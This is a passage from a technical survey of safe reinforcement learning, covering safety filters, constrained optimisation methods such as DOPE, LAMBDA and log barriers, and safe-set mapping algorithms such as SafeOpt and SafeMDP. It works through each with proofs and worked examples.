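In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns reward for clearing them up, so the reward can encourage collisions. The monitor prevented this, and it didn't reduce reward much in any of the four tasks. However, both agents struggled with the last two tasks, so those results provide little evidence about whether filtered learning reaches the optimum.

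### A filter that blocks nothing safe

Oh and colleagues set out to close the gap between accepted policies and safe ones. In their problem the probability that the agent ever fails must be exactly zero. They take the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the agent in that set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. Their theorem has four main conditions:

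- The largest safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- The learning algorithm converges on problems of this kind.

Under these conditions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and the learner still converges with the filter in place. Any policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it runs through the same filter after training. Without the filter, it may take unsafe actions.

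The main step of the proof is short. In every state, the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, and so

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)],

where φ is the filter, V is the value of a state and s′ is the next state. The two problems have the same equation for their optimal values, so the values themselves are the same. Hunt and colleagues did not identify the largest safe set, which is why Oh and colleagues regard the earlier theorem as falling short of full optimality.

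Requiring a failure probability of exactly zero also limits where the theorem applies. Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. If such noise affects every part of the state, every action has a nonzero chance of landing the agent in a failure state, so the largest safe set is empty. To use the theorem, designers have to bound the disturbances.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. Before accepting an action, one of their filters simulated the action and then 100 steps of a fallback policy to check that the car could come to a stop. With this filter, the car never broke the safety limits during training in five runs of each task, and its final performance matched or beat that of an unfiltered learner and a standard constrained learner. A second filter needed less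 computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of those two learners.

These results are good evidence that a filtered policy can still earn high reward. But the violation counts cover only the period when the task policy was being trained. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps in simulation, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for each task. Designers can train a policy to be safe this way if the simulator is accurate and failures in it do no harm.

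### Permissiveness

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety filters can cause "arbitrarily bad exploration" and therefore don't guarantee an optimal policy. Wendl and colleagues also say that several methods using filters or backup policies lack optimality guarantees.

Whether the objection holds depends on how permissive the filter is, meaning how few safe actions it blocks. In the corridor, a filter that allows only cells 4, 5 and 6 limits the agent to a reward of 0.6 per step, when cell 8 would give 1. If cell 8 gave 100, the loss would be 99.4 per step, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. A filter that blocks only the step into cell 10 causes no loss, even if the learning algorithm is the same.

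The number of safe states a filter wrongly blocks is a poor guide to how much return the agent loses. A filter that wrongly ruled out cells 0 to 3 and cell 9 would block half the safe cells without changing the agent's best return. One that wrongly ruled out only cell 7 would cut the agent off from cell 8. Oh and colleagues conclude that a "sufficiently permissive" filter preserves performance, but their theorem covers only a perfect filter and does not limit the loss from a nearly perfect one.

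The theorem does not fully answer the argument of As and colleagues, because their agent starts without knowing the dynamics. Its designers cannot compute the largest safe set in advance, so they cannot build the perfect filter that the theorem requires. The theorem is a much stronger reply when the robot has a reliable model.

Designers can also make a fixed region more permissive by choosing carefully what it describes. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) trains a safety policy in simulation, freezes it, and then lets a second policy learn to reach goals. The safety policy takes over when its estimates suggest that it might soon be unable to recover. A drone's dynamics are usually the same everywhere, so a drone that can recover from a tilt in one place can usually do so in another, which lets it explore places it has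 never visited. In simulated trials with a drone and a balancing pole, the method reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them. The paper does not prove that the method is safe.

A fixed filter permanently blocks any safe behaviour that its model wrongly excludes. Suppose the vehicle's brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², twice the rate its designers assumed. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for a second would then be safe, since the vehicle could stop within 7.6 metres, but the monitor still rejects it. Each time the learner proposes it, the vehicle takes a different action, and the learner sees only that action's result. More training does not help, because the filter does not learn from the data. By contrast, an agent that underestimates the reward of a permitted action can discover its mistake by trying the action.

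Evidence of the error may still turn up, because the vehicle's speed falls faster than the model predicts whenever it brakes hard. If the designers used these speed readings to update the braking rate in the formula, the limit on acceleration would rise from 0.74 to about 2.2 m/s², but the region would then no longer be fixed in advance.

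## Seeking reward inside a region verified from data

An agent that corrects its braking rate from speed readings updates its safe region as data arrive. In several methods that generalise this idea, the agent re-estimates what is safe after each batch of experience but still chooses its behaviour for reward, so the region grows only through measurements the agent happens to make while seeking reward.

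### One learning round

The agent keeps a set M of models of the environment that fit the data so far. Let J_r(π, f) be the expected total reward of policy π if model f is correct, and J_c(π, f) its expected total cost. With a cost budget d, the agent solves

max over π of [max over f in M of J_r(π, f)], subject to max over f′ in M of J_c(π, f′) ≤ d.

The two inner maximisations can use different models, so the agent judges reward by the most favourable model and cost by the least favourable one. If M contains the true environment, the policy's true cost cannot exceed its worst cost in M, which the constraint keeps within budget. A greedy version uses an average or best estimate of the reward instead of the highest plausible one.

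As an invented example, suppose a warehouse robot may scrape the shelves at most 10 times a day on average. Its models give these ranges:

| Option | Deliveries per day | Scrapes per day | Scrapes, after a day at medium speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40–45 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| Medium | 50–70 | 4–9 | 5–6 |
| Fast | 60–95 | 6–16 | 7–9.5 |
| Short cut over a ramp | 50–120 | 5–30 | 5–30 |
| Slow trips to the foot of the ramp | 10–15 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

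In the first round, the slow, medium and ramp-foot options pass the cost test, and medium has the highest plausible reward. The robot runs it for a day, adds the data and refits its models. It learns that its wheels grip the floor better than the most pessimistic model predicted. This brings the fast option within budget, so the robot tries it next.

The verified safe set has grown, although the robot was only trying to make more deliveries. But the ramp has a different surface, so driving on the floor gives the robot no information about the ramp. Trips to the foot of the ramp would provide that information, but the robot never makes them because they yield at most 15 deliveries.

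### Valuing safety by the reward it could unlock

The 2018 method of Wachi and colleagues applies a similar idea to a safety limit at every state. The agent plans twice. One plan stays inside the pessimistic safe set and has value J̄. The other also allows states whose safety is uncertain and has value Ĵ. The agent moves to the verified state with the highest

J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose state A has a value of 6 in both plans, while B has a pessimistic value of 5 and an optimistic value of 9. With η = 0.5, B scores 7 and the agent goes there. With η = 0.2, B scores only 5.8 and the agent prefers A.

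The method therefore gives some weight to learning about safety, since Ĵ − J̄ is the return the agent could gain if the uncertain states turned out to be safe. But an uncertain state that could not raise the return adds nothing to the score. The agent also plans as if its beliefs about safety will not change, so it does not value a low-reward state for the measurements it could take there.

Wachi and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones by Moldovan and Abbeel and by Turchetta and colleagues on 100 random grids and two Martian terrains, the second at Holden Crater. The scores on the grids are relative to an agent that knew everything in advance.

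| Agent | Random grids | First terrain | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues, 2016 | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2018 | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

The 2018 method earned the most reward of the three learners while exploring the least, though its lead on the random grids was small. At Holden Crater, knowing which states were safe would have added only 11 to its reward, and also knowing where the reward was would have added another 380. The rover earned reward only inside a region of scientific interest. Until it found that region, every direction looked equally good, so it moved at random.

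The method's convergence theorem shows that the computed score approaches the weighted average of the best optimistic and pessimistic values, but not that the agent's reward approaches that of the best safe policy.

### DOPE

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) bounds the shortfall from the best safe policy. The setting has finitely many states and actions, unknown transition probabilities, and episodes of H steps. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost d_b is known and below the budget d.

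After each episode, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) adjusts its estimates for every state and action. Let β_c be the uncertainty about the immediate reward and cost, and β_p the uncertainty about the next state. Written for a reward to maximise, the adjustments are

cost: ĉ + β_c + Hβ_p

reward: r̂ + (3Hβ_c + H²β_p)/(d − d_b).

The agent then chooses a policy and a plausible transition model that together maximise the adjusted reward while keeping the adjusted cost within d. It uses this favourable model to calculate both reward and cost, but the cost penalty is large enough to cover the error this could cause.

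The reward bonus has to be large because the cost penalty discourages the agent from trying anything unfamiliar. In one experiment, which simulates media streaming with H = 10, d = 5 and d_b = 1, the formulas add 10 to the cost and 25 to the reward for each unit of β_p.

At first the uncertainty is so large that even the baseline may fail the adjusted cost test. DOPE therefore runs only the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. This number grows with 1/(d − d_b)², so halving the margin between baseline and budget quadruples it. The agent runs the baseline during this phase because no other policy is known to be safe, not to gather information that would expand the safe set.

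DOPE fits better among the reward-seeking methods because it adds its bonus to the task reward in a single objective, the bonus shrinks as data accumulate, and the agent has no separate stage for trying to enlarge the safe set. The bonus does provide a better argument for grouping DOPE with safety-learning methods, since it rewards the agent for visiting poorly known states and actions regardless of their task reward.

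Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy DOPE uses stays within budget and its cumulative regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. In simulation, DOPE stayed within budget and had lower regret than OptPess-LP, an earlier method with the same safety guarantee. OptPess-LP's cost estimates were so pessimistic that it kept returning to the baseline for long stretches.

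### Bayesian world models

DOPE counts visits to each state, which is impossible when the agent sees camera images and may never see the same image twice. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova et al., 2022) applies the formula with neural networks instead. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, learns a world model, a network that compresses images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The model is Bayesian because the agent keeps an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights.

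In each round, LAMBDA draws several models from this distribution, for example five. It simulates the current policy in each and takes the highest estimated reward and the highest estimated cost. A multiplier λ sets the weight on cost, and LAMBDA updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c − d)),

where μ is a step size. The weight rises when the estimated cost is over budget and falls when it is under. Because the world model is differentiable, LAMBDA can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect predicted reward and cost. After many such updates, it runs the policy for one real episode and adds the data. By the paper's count, it uses 12 million simulated steps for each real episode of 1,000 steps.

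As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 cost units per episode. It was the only method whose final policy met the budget on all six. It needed 1 to 2 million steps, whereas the model-free methods had 10 million on most tasks and 100 million on one. It failed to learn a box-pushing task. Combining optimistic reward with pessimistic cost produced safer and better policies than averaging the sampled models.

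But LAMBDA did not keep the robots within budget throughout training. It can begin with a random policy, and its total cost during learning was similar to that of the earlier methods. The paper leaves safety during learning as an open problem. The highest of five sampled costs is also a weak upper bound on the true cost. If the true cost were another draw from the same distribution, it would exceed all five samples one time in six.

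### Log barriers

A log barrier addresses part of this problem by keeping every policy update inside the limit. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the algorithm, LB-SGD, for general optimisation problems. With one cost limit and policy parameters θ, the agent maximises

B(θ) = J_r(θ) + η log(d − J_c(θ)),

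where η > 0 now sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the remaining margin, d − J_c, approaches zero. The direction of each update is

∇B = ∇J_r − η∇J_c/(d − J_c).

With η = 1, the weight on reducing cost is 0.1 when the margin is 10, and 10 when the margin is 0.1, so the agent follows reward freely while it is far from the limit and turns away from it as it gets close.

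A long step could still jump over the barrier, so the algorithm also limits the step length. Suppose the expected cost changes by at most L per unit of movement in θ. If the agent moves no further than (d − J_c)/(2L), the cost can rise by at most half the margin d − J_c. In the worst case, a margin of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, but never reaches zero. Usmanova and colleagues use a less cautious rule, based on how fast the gradients can change, that also preserves half the margin. Because the agent has to estimate the margin, it uses a lower confidence bound, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

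The agent verifies only the small neighbourhood of its current policy that it needs for the next step, so it never has to list the safe policies. That neighbourhood moves in whatever direction improves B. The first policy must be strictly within budget because the method cannot safely recover from a start outside it.

The barrier also keeps the agent slightly short of the limit. If driving at speed x earns reward x and incurs cost x, with a cost budget of 10, then B is highest at x = 10 − η. With η = 1, the agent settles at 9. A smaller η lets the agent get closer to the limit, but the agent then divides by a small and noisy margin, so it needs more measurements per step.

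Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, calculate that a reinforcement learning agent exploring safely needs a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ to come within ε of the best achievable reward. For a comparable method that only keeps the average violation at zero, the number grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as much data with the safe method, compared with 16 times with the other.

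The two papers also differ in what they prove about the final policy. For general problems, Usmanova and colleagues show only that their algorithm reaches a point where small changes no longer help. Ni and Kamgarpour show that their algorithm gets close to the best policy, assuming a sufficiently flexible class of policies and allowing for an error that depends on that class.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) combines the log barrier with pessimistic cost estimates from a Bayesian world model. In tasks with image observations, this method beat earlier ones on both safety and reward.

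### The case for choosing by reward

Apart from any start-up phase, these methods spend every episode on the task, so the agent earns reward while it learns. In DOPE's regret bound, the average reward shortfall per episode roughly halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

They also work with the usual tools of deep learning. LB-SGD needs only gradient steps, and LAMBDA trained a walking robot from images. The ActSafe paper, whose method uses the formula above only after a stage of learning about safety, says that methods with an explicit safe set of policies are limited to simple controllers with few parameters. For the Gaussian-process methods that keep such a set, the number of measurements can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

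Wendl and colleagues accept that log-barrier and related methods scale well, but object that these methods often don't address how to collect informative data. The robot that never visits the foot of the ramp has this problem. How much it loses depends on whether the shortcut is both safe and faster.

### Learning the limit by breaking it

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and primal-dual methods also maximise reward under a cost limit and scale to large neural networks. But the agent may exceed the limit during training, so it learns about safety partly from its own violations.

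A primal-dual method adjusts a multiplier much as LAMBDA does, but typically from real episodes, so the multiplier rises only after a policy has exceeded the budget. Theorems for these methods often bound only the average violation. With a budget of 25, policies that alternate between costs of 15 and 35 have an average violation of zero, even though every second policy is unsafe. CPO tries to stay within the budget at every update, but Ni and Kamgarpour point out that its guarantee relies on exact gradients, which an agent in an unknown environment can only estimate.

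Early failures can also make an agent too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a grid world where an agent must cross an island without entering the water. Falling in brings a penalty and ends the episode. A standard DQN agent learned from its early falls to expect low returns everywhere, even far from the water. It then stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. The same kind of agent, when also given each cell's distance from the water, explored more widely and learned to reach the goal.

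An over-cautious filter can have a similar effect without any early penalties. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) examine a filter trained on related tasks. It marks an action as unsafe if its estimated value is below the average for that state, so it marks some actions as unsafe even where nothing is dangerous. When the only reward is at the goal, the agent can get stuck in a safe area. To address this, they apply the filter only in states that resemble ones where the agent has previously encountered danger.

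Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict how many steps separate each state from an unsafe one, and gave this prediction to the agent. They tested it on a simulated robot hand that must turn a pen without dropping it. The figures are averages over five runs. TRPO-PID is a primal-dual method, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost.

| Method | Drops in training | Drops with the prediction | Final return | Final return with the prediction |
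|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 4,809 | 5,963 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 7,893 | 8,800 |

The prediction reduced failures and raised reward for all three methods, which suggests that inaccurate estimates of where the danger lay had limited their performance. This result does not prove that early penalties were the cause, since the island experiment used a different algorithm. The hand still dropped the pen thousands of times, and training the network requires such failures as examples.

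## Learning which states are safe before seeking reward

The warehouse robot never drove to the foot of the ramp because trips there would have led to few deliveries. An agent that first learns which states are safe would have gone there early to find out whether the ramp was safe, and focused on deliveries later. Wendl and colleagues call this order "expand-then-explore-exploit".

A mapper doesn't need reward to guide it to the states that the best safe policy uses. After mapping, it faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem inside a fixed region, much as if its designers had computed the region in advance. Its designers can then prove that its final policy is close to the best that any safe learner could find from the same seed. Because the map doesn't depend on the reward, the agent can reuse it for a different task in the same environment.

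### Expanders and maximisers

The approach grew out of a simpler problem in which the learner can try any option next, without moving through other states to reach it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a doctor choosing settings for an electrical stimulator that helps patients with spinal cord injuries. Each trial of a setting x gives a noisy reading of the response f(x), and the doctor must avoid settings whose response is below a threshold h, so f serves as both the reward and the safety function.

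Their algorithm, SafeOpt, keeps a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for every setting, and verifies new settings with the Lipschitz rule. Inside the verified safe set S it picks out two groups:

expanders: G = {x in S : u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S}

maximisers: M = {x in S : u(x) ≥ the highest lower bound in S}.

An expander is a setting in S that would let SafeOpt verify a new setting as safe if the expander's true value were as high as its upper bound. A maximiser is a setting that could still be the best in S. SafeOpt measures the setting with the widest interval, w(x) = u(x) − l(x), across both groups.

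Suppose settings 1 to 4 are verified and higher ones are not. The threshold is 0, and f changes by at most 1 from one setting to the next.

| Setting | Bounds on f | Width | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.4 | 0.6 | Maximiser |
| 3 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.4 | Maximiser |
| 4 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.8 | Expander |

SafeOpt measures setting 4, although that setting cannot be the best of the four. If the lower bound there rises to 1, setting 5 becomes safe to try. Setting 6 might then become safe to try too, and its response could be as high as 3.3.

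The widest interval is a sensible choice because a noisy reading is most informative where the agent is most uncertain. Repeated readings at an expander either raise its lower bound enough to verify a new setting or lower its upper bound until it is no longer an expander. Readings at the maximisers narrow down which setting is best. Each reading tends to shrink the interval at the measured setting, so the widest interval is eventually in the other group, and SafeOpt samples there next. Once no interval in either group is wider than ε, the verified setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best one that a safe learner with accuracy ε could reach.

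Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which always measures the verified option with the highest upper bound. In the example, Safe-UCB starts with setting 2. Setting 2's true value is at least 1.8, so its upper bound can never fall below 1.8, and Safe-UCB never tries setting 4. Safe-UCB behaves like the reward-seeking agent in the corridor, except that here the agent has to learn the reward.

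In simulations with 100 random functions and 100 starting points for each, SafeOpt came closer on average than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value within 100 measurements. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it did not investigate low-reward options near the edge of the safe set. But the two methods did about equally well on data from spinal stimulation in rats, where both explored a large part of the reachable set. This suggests that seeking reward can be enough when good options lead to other good ones.

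### Two aims, two stages

SafeOpt alternates between expanding the safe set and looking for the best option. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two aims in an algorithm called StageOpt. The reward f can differ from the safety functions g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which has its own threshold. A method that mixes the aims would have to compare, say, uncertainty about gripping force with uncertainty about temperature, and there is no natural way to convert newtons to degrees.

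In its first stage, StageOpt measures the expander with the widest safety interval. It moves on when every expander's interval is narrower than ε or when it reaches a time limit. In the second stage, it measures the verified option with the highest upper bound on reward, which is the Safe-UCB rule. Alone, that rule can get stuck in a small safe set, but after the first stage the set already contains nearly everything the agent could have verified.

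The two stages can also use different measurements. A doctor could first ask patients only whether a setting is comfortable, and later run the more laborious test of whether it helps them.

In simulations where the safety functions varied a tenth as much as the reward, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best option sooner. Sui and colleagues attribute StageOpt's better choices to the rule it uses in the second stage, so some of the advantage may come from that rule rather than from separating the stages.

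They also used a version of StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a patient paralysed in all four limbs. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it never tried an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and from about the 400th its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' own best choice. This is encouraging evidence that mapping the safe region is practical with a person in the loop, but it comes from one patient. The method also assumes that the patient's response to each pattern stays the same, so any recovery over the ten weeks could have made the later patterns look better than they were.

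### When the agent has to travel

A stimulator can jump from any setting to any other, whereas a rover has to drive. Turchetta and colleagues adapted the expander idea to this case in SafeMDP, the algorithm that the corridor's full mapper follows. They describe one round of expansion as an operation on sets. If the agent knows the safety of every state in X to within ε, the most it can verify next is

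R_ε(X) = R_safe(X) ∩ R_reach(X) ∩ R_return(X).

R_safe(X) contains X and every state s with g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in X. R_reach(X) and R_return(X) impose SafeMDP's other two conditions, that the agent can reach a state in one action and return from it safely.

The way back may be long and may differ from the way in. For example, a rover may drive down a bank too steep to climb if a gentler route leads back and every part of that route passes the safety test. Safety on a slope therefore depends on the direction of travel as well as the location. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by adding an extra state for each action, so that "driving north from here" has its own safety value.

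Another test on the Martian terrain left out expanders. The rover measured whichever safe move it was most uncertain about, even if the result could not have shown that anything new was safe. It stayed safe, but it covered only a small part of the reachable area in the time SafeMDP took to cover most of it. Taking measurements at the edge of the known safe area therefore expanded that area much faster than measuring wherever uncertainty was highest.

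### Exploration of safety, then reward

SafeMDP has no reward to maximise. Wachi and Sui add one, and their SNO-MDP shows most clearly how this approach differs from reward-seeking. They call the first step "exploration of safety". The agent repeatedly sets itself the target

ξ = argmax over s in G of w(s), where w(s) = u(s) − l(s)

and G contains the expanders in its verified set. It drives to ξ by the shortest verified path and updates its models of safety and reward along the way. It stops when

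max over s in G of w(s) ≤ ε.

Reward has no influence on the target or on the stopping rule. Only in the second step does the agent solve

J(s) = max over verified next states s′ of [U(s′) + γJ(s′)],

where U is the upper bound on reward. This is optimism of the R-MAX kind, confined to the verified region. The reward-seeking methods, by contrast, maximise reward from the start, and their safety bounds improve as a side effect.

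Wachi and Sui split the problem because, once the safe region is fixed, the agent can ignore its remaining uncertainty about safety and deal only with uncertainty about the reward. Learning theory already has guarantees for that problem. They acknowledge that the stopping rule can take a great many steps to satisfy, so they added early stopping.

### CoLSAFE-MDP

In CoLSAFE-MDP, Murali and colleagues keep the two steps but replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. They assume a finite set of states, known and deterministic transitions, a known Lipschitz constant L for both reward and safety, and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

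The estimate of safety at state s is a weighted average of the readings taken nearby:

ĝ(s) = θ(s)/κ(s), with θ(s) = Σ K(s, s_τ)·y_τ and κ(s) = Σ K(s, s_τ).

Here y_τ is the reading taken at state s_τ, and the weight K is positive up to a distance λ and zero beyond it. For every state, the agent stores θ, κ and ν, where ν is the sum of the squared weights. When the agent takes a reading y, it adds K·y to θ, K to κ and K² to ν at each state within λ. It estimates reward in the same way.

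If all the weights are 1 and the first two readings near a state are 1.2 and 1.0, then θ = 2.2 and κ = 2, and the estimate is 1.1. A third reading of 0.8 makes θ = 3 and κ = 3, so the estimate drops to 1.0. The agent never has to revisit old readings, so its updates don't slow down as data accumulate.

The true value lies within β(s) of the estimate, where

β(s) = Lλ + (σ/κ)·√(1 + ν)·√(2 ln[(2|S|/δ)·√(1 + ν)]),

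|S| is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If no reading has come from within λ, β(s) is infinite. Murali and colleagues tested a grid of 400 states with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With equal weights, these settings give a β of 0.333 after one nearby reading, 0.142 after ten and 0.100 after a hundred. It never falls to 0.08, the value of Lλ.

The mapping phase then runs as follows:

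1. Set θ, κ and ν to zero. Give each seed state the safety interval [h, ∞) and every other state (−∞, ∞).
2. Work out the pessimistic and optimistic safe sets, keeping only states that the agent can reach and return from.
3. Find the expanders. Here an expander is a verified state from which one action leads to a state that is in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one.
4. Choose the expander with the widest interval as the target. If there are no expanders, choose the widest interval in the whole verified set.
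5. Drive to the target by the shortest path inside the verified set, taking readings.
6. Update the estimates, and intersect each new safety interval with the old one so that intervals never widen.
7. Return to step 2, unless every verified state now has w(s) ≤ 2β̄, where β̄ is an accuracy that the designer chooses.

After that, the agent starts seeking reward. It assigns each action the upper bound on the reward of the state that action leads to, capped at the largest possible reward. It uses these values to plan the best route through the verified set, acts, and keeps updating its reward estimates.

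The stopping rule is stricter than the one in SNO-MDP, which covers only the expanders, so it requires more measurements. Because the agent measures reward and safety together and β(s) is the same for both, by the time mapping ends it also has a fairly accurate estimate of the reward everywhere it may go.

### Why the agent stays safe

In the safety proof, the bound for each state and each of the two functions has at most a δ/(2|S|) chance of ever failing. There are 2|S| such bounds, so the chance that any of them ever fails is at most δ. The rest of the proof assumes that none does. The true safety g(s) then lies in every interval the agent computes for s, and therefore in their intersection, so l(s) ≤ g(s) at all times.

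If the lower bounds are correct, every state in the verified set is safe by induction. The seed is safe by assumption, and a later state is added only if it passes the Lipschitz rule from a state already in the set. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

This proof holds however the agent chooses its targets, so an agent that seeks reward within the same verified set would be just as safe. The argument for learning which states are safe before seeking reward must therefore depend on what the agent can eventually reach.

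### How long mapping can take

If β̄ is greater than Lλ, a finite number N of readings near a state brings β(s) down to β̄. Murali and colleagues argue that the agent can therefore choose each state as its target at most N times. With |S| states there are at most |S|·N trips. If D is the longest shortest path between two verified states, mapping ends within

D·|S|·N

moves. The bound for SNO-MDP has a similar form. It multiplies a measure of travel distance by the number of reachable states and by a factor that grows as 1/ε².

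For the 400-state grid with β̄ = 0.1, N is 97. If the whole grid is safe, D is 38, the distance between opposite corners, and the bound is about 1.5 million moves. Real runs should be much shorter, because each reading also counts for neighbouring states and most trips don't cross the whole grid. N rises steeply as β̄ approaches the floor of 0.08. Lowering β̄ from 0.1 to 0.09 halves the distance to the floor and raises N to about 400.

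The counting argument is incomplete because it requires every target to have an interval wider than 2β̄, but the algorithm prioritizes expanders even when their intervals are already narrower. Suppose that Lλ = 0.2 in the corridor, and that cells 9 and 10 have true safety values of 1.0 and 0.3. To verify cell 10, the agent needs a lower bound of at least 1.0 at cell 9. However many readings it takes there, the lower bound stays at or below 0.8 and the upper bound at or above 1.2. The agent can neither verify cell 10 nor rule it out, so cell 9 remains an expander forever.

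Meanwhile the agent has verified cell 0 from a distance without measuring it. Cell 0 is at the end of the corridor and is never an expander, so the agent doesn't go there while cell 9 is still an expander. It keeps measuring cell 9, and mapping never ends. A small change to step 4 would repair the proof. When no expander has an interval wider than 2β̄, the agent should target the cell with the widest interval in the whole verified set. Every target then has an interval wider than 2β̄, and the bound holds.

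### How good the final policy is

When mapping ends, the upper bound on reward at any verified state is at most 2β̄ above the true reward. An agent that plans with these upper bounds overestimates the value of its policy by at most

2β̄ + 2β̄γ + 2β̄γ² + … = 2β̄/(1 − γ).

Under the upper bounds, the value of the best policy π* within the verified set is at least its true value, and the value of the agent's policy π is at least that of π*. The true value of π is therefore at most 2β̄/(1 − γ) below the true value of π*.

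With β̄ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall could be as large as 20. This is a weak guarantee if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the highest possible return is then 100. Because β̄ must exceed 0.08, more mapping would not bring the bound on the shortfall below 16 at these settings. The designer could reduce λ, but each reading would then give information about fewer states, so the agent would need more readings.

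### What "complete" means

A policy close to the best in the verified set is only as good as the set. Turchetta and colleagues call exploration complete if the final verified set X satisfies

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ X ⊆ R̄₀(S₀),

where S₀ is the seed set and R̄_ε(S₀) is the result of applying R_ε to it until nothing more is added. The agent must find everything that a learner could verify from the seed with accuracy ε. It can never find more than a learner with perfect measurements would, because its lower bounds never exceed the true values.

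The proof of the first inclusion shows why measuring the expanders is enough. Suppose the agent has stopped with a verified set X, and that a state s outside X passes the safety test with accuracy ε. Then some s′ in X satisfies g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. The upper bound u(s′) is at least g(s′), so u(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, which makes s′ an expander. The agent stops only when every expander's interval is at most ε wide, so l(s′) ≥ g(s′) − ε. Therefore l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, and s already passes the agent's own safety test. Turchetta and colleagues show that the conditions for reaching s and returning from it also hold, so s would already be in X.

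The choice of ε can greatly change how many cells the guarantee covers. In the original corridor, cell 5 is the seed and has a true safety of 1.3, and verifying a neighbour requires a lower bound of at least 1. With ε = 0.3, the guarantee covers all ten cells from 0 to 9. With ε = 0.4, it covers only cell 5, since 1.3 − 0.4 is less than 1. The agent may well do better, as the full mapper did when its readings happened to be exact, but this isn't guaranteed. No value of ε extends the guarantee to safe cells beyond an unsafe gap.

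Murali and colleagues do not prove completeness for CoLSAFE-MDP. Their proof about the final policy relies on a lemma from Wachi and Sui that assumes completeness. The argument above still applies with ε = 2β̄ if the agent recomputes its verified set after the last reading and resumes mapping if the set has grown. The final policy is then within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best policy that stays inside R̄_ε(S₀). A larger β̄ weakens this guarantee because it increases the possible shortfall and can shrink the region that the comparison policy must stay inside.

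## Learning safety through a model, or for its own sake

The mappers described so far measure safety at their current state, and most of them know where each action leads. A robot with unfamiliar dynamics can do neither, so it has to learn a model of how it moves and use that model to predict which behaviour is safe. Each measurement improves the model, which can let the robot verify the safety of behaviour it has never tried.

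### When the model is the product

Sometimes designers want only a model of the system, with no reward to maximise. Engineers testing an engine, for example, may need to predict its temperature at any speed and load, when each measurement is expensive and some settings would damage the engine. Safe active learning chooses the most informative measurements while avoiding dangerous settings.

Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, developed a method for systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines. One Gaussian process predicts the quantity of interest, and a second classifies settings as safe or unsafe. The method next samples the safe setting whose prediction has the highest differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. A Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²), so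 this is the safe setting with the largest predictive variance. They also derive an upper bound on the probability of failure.

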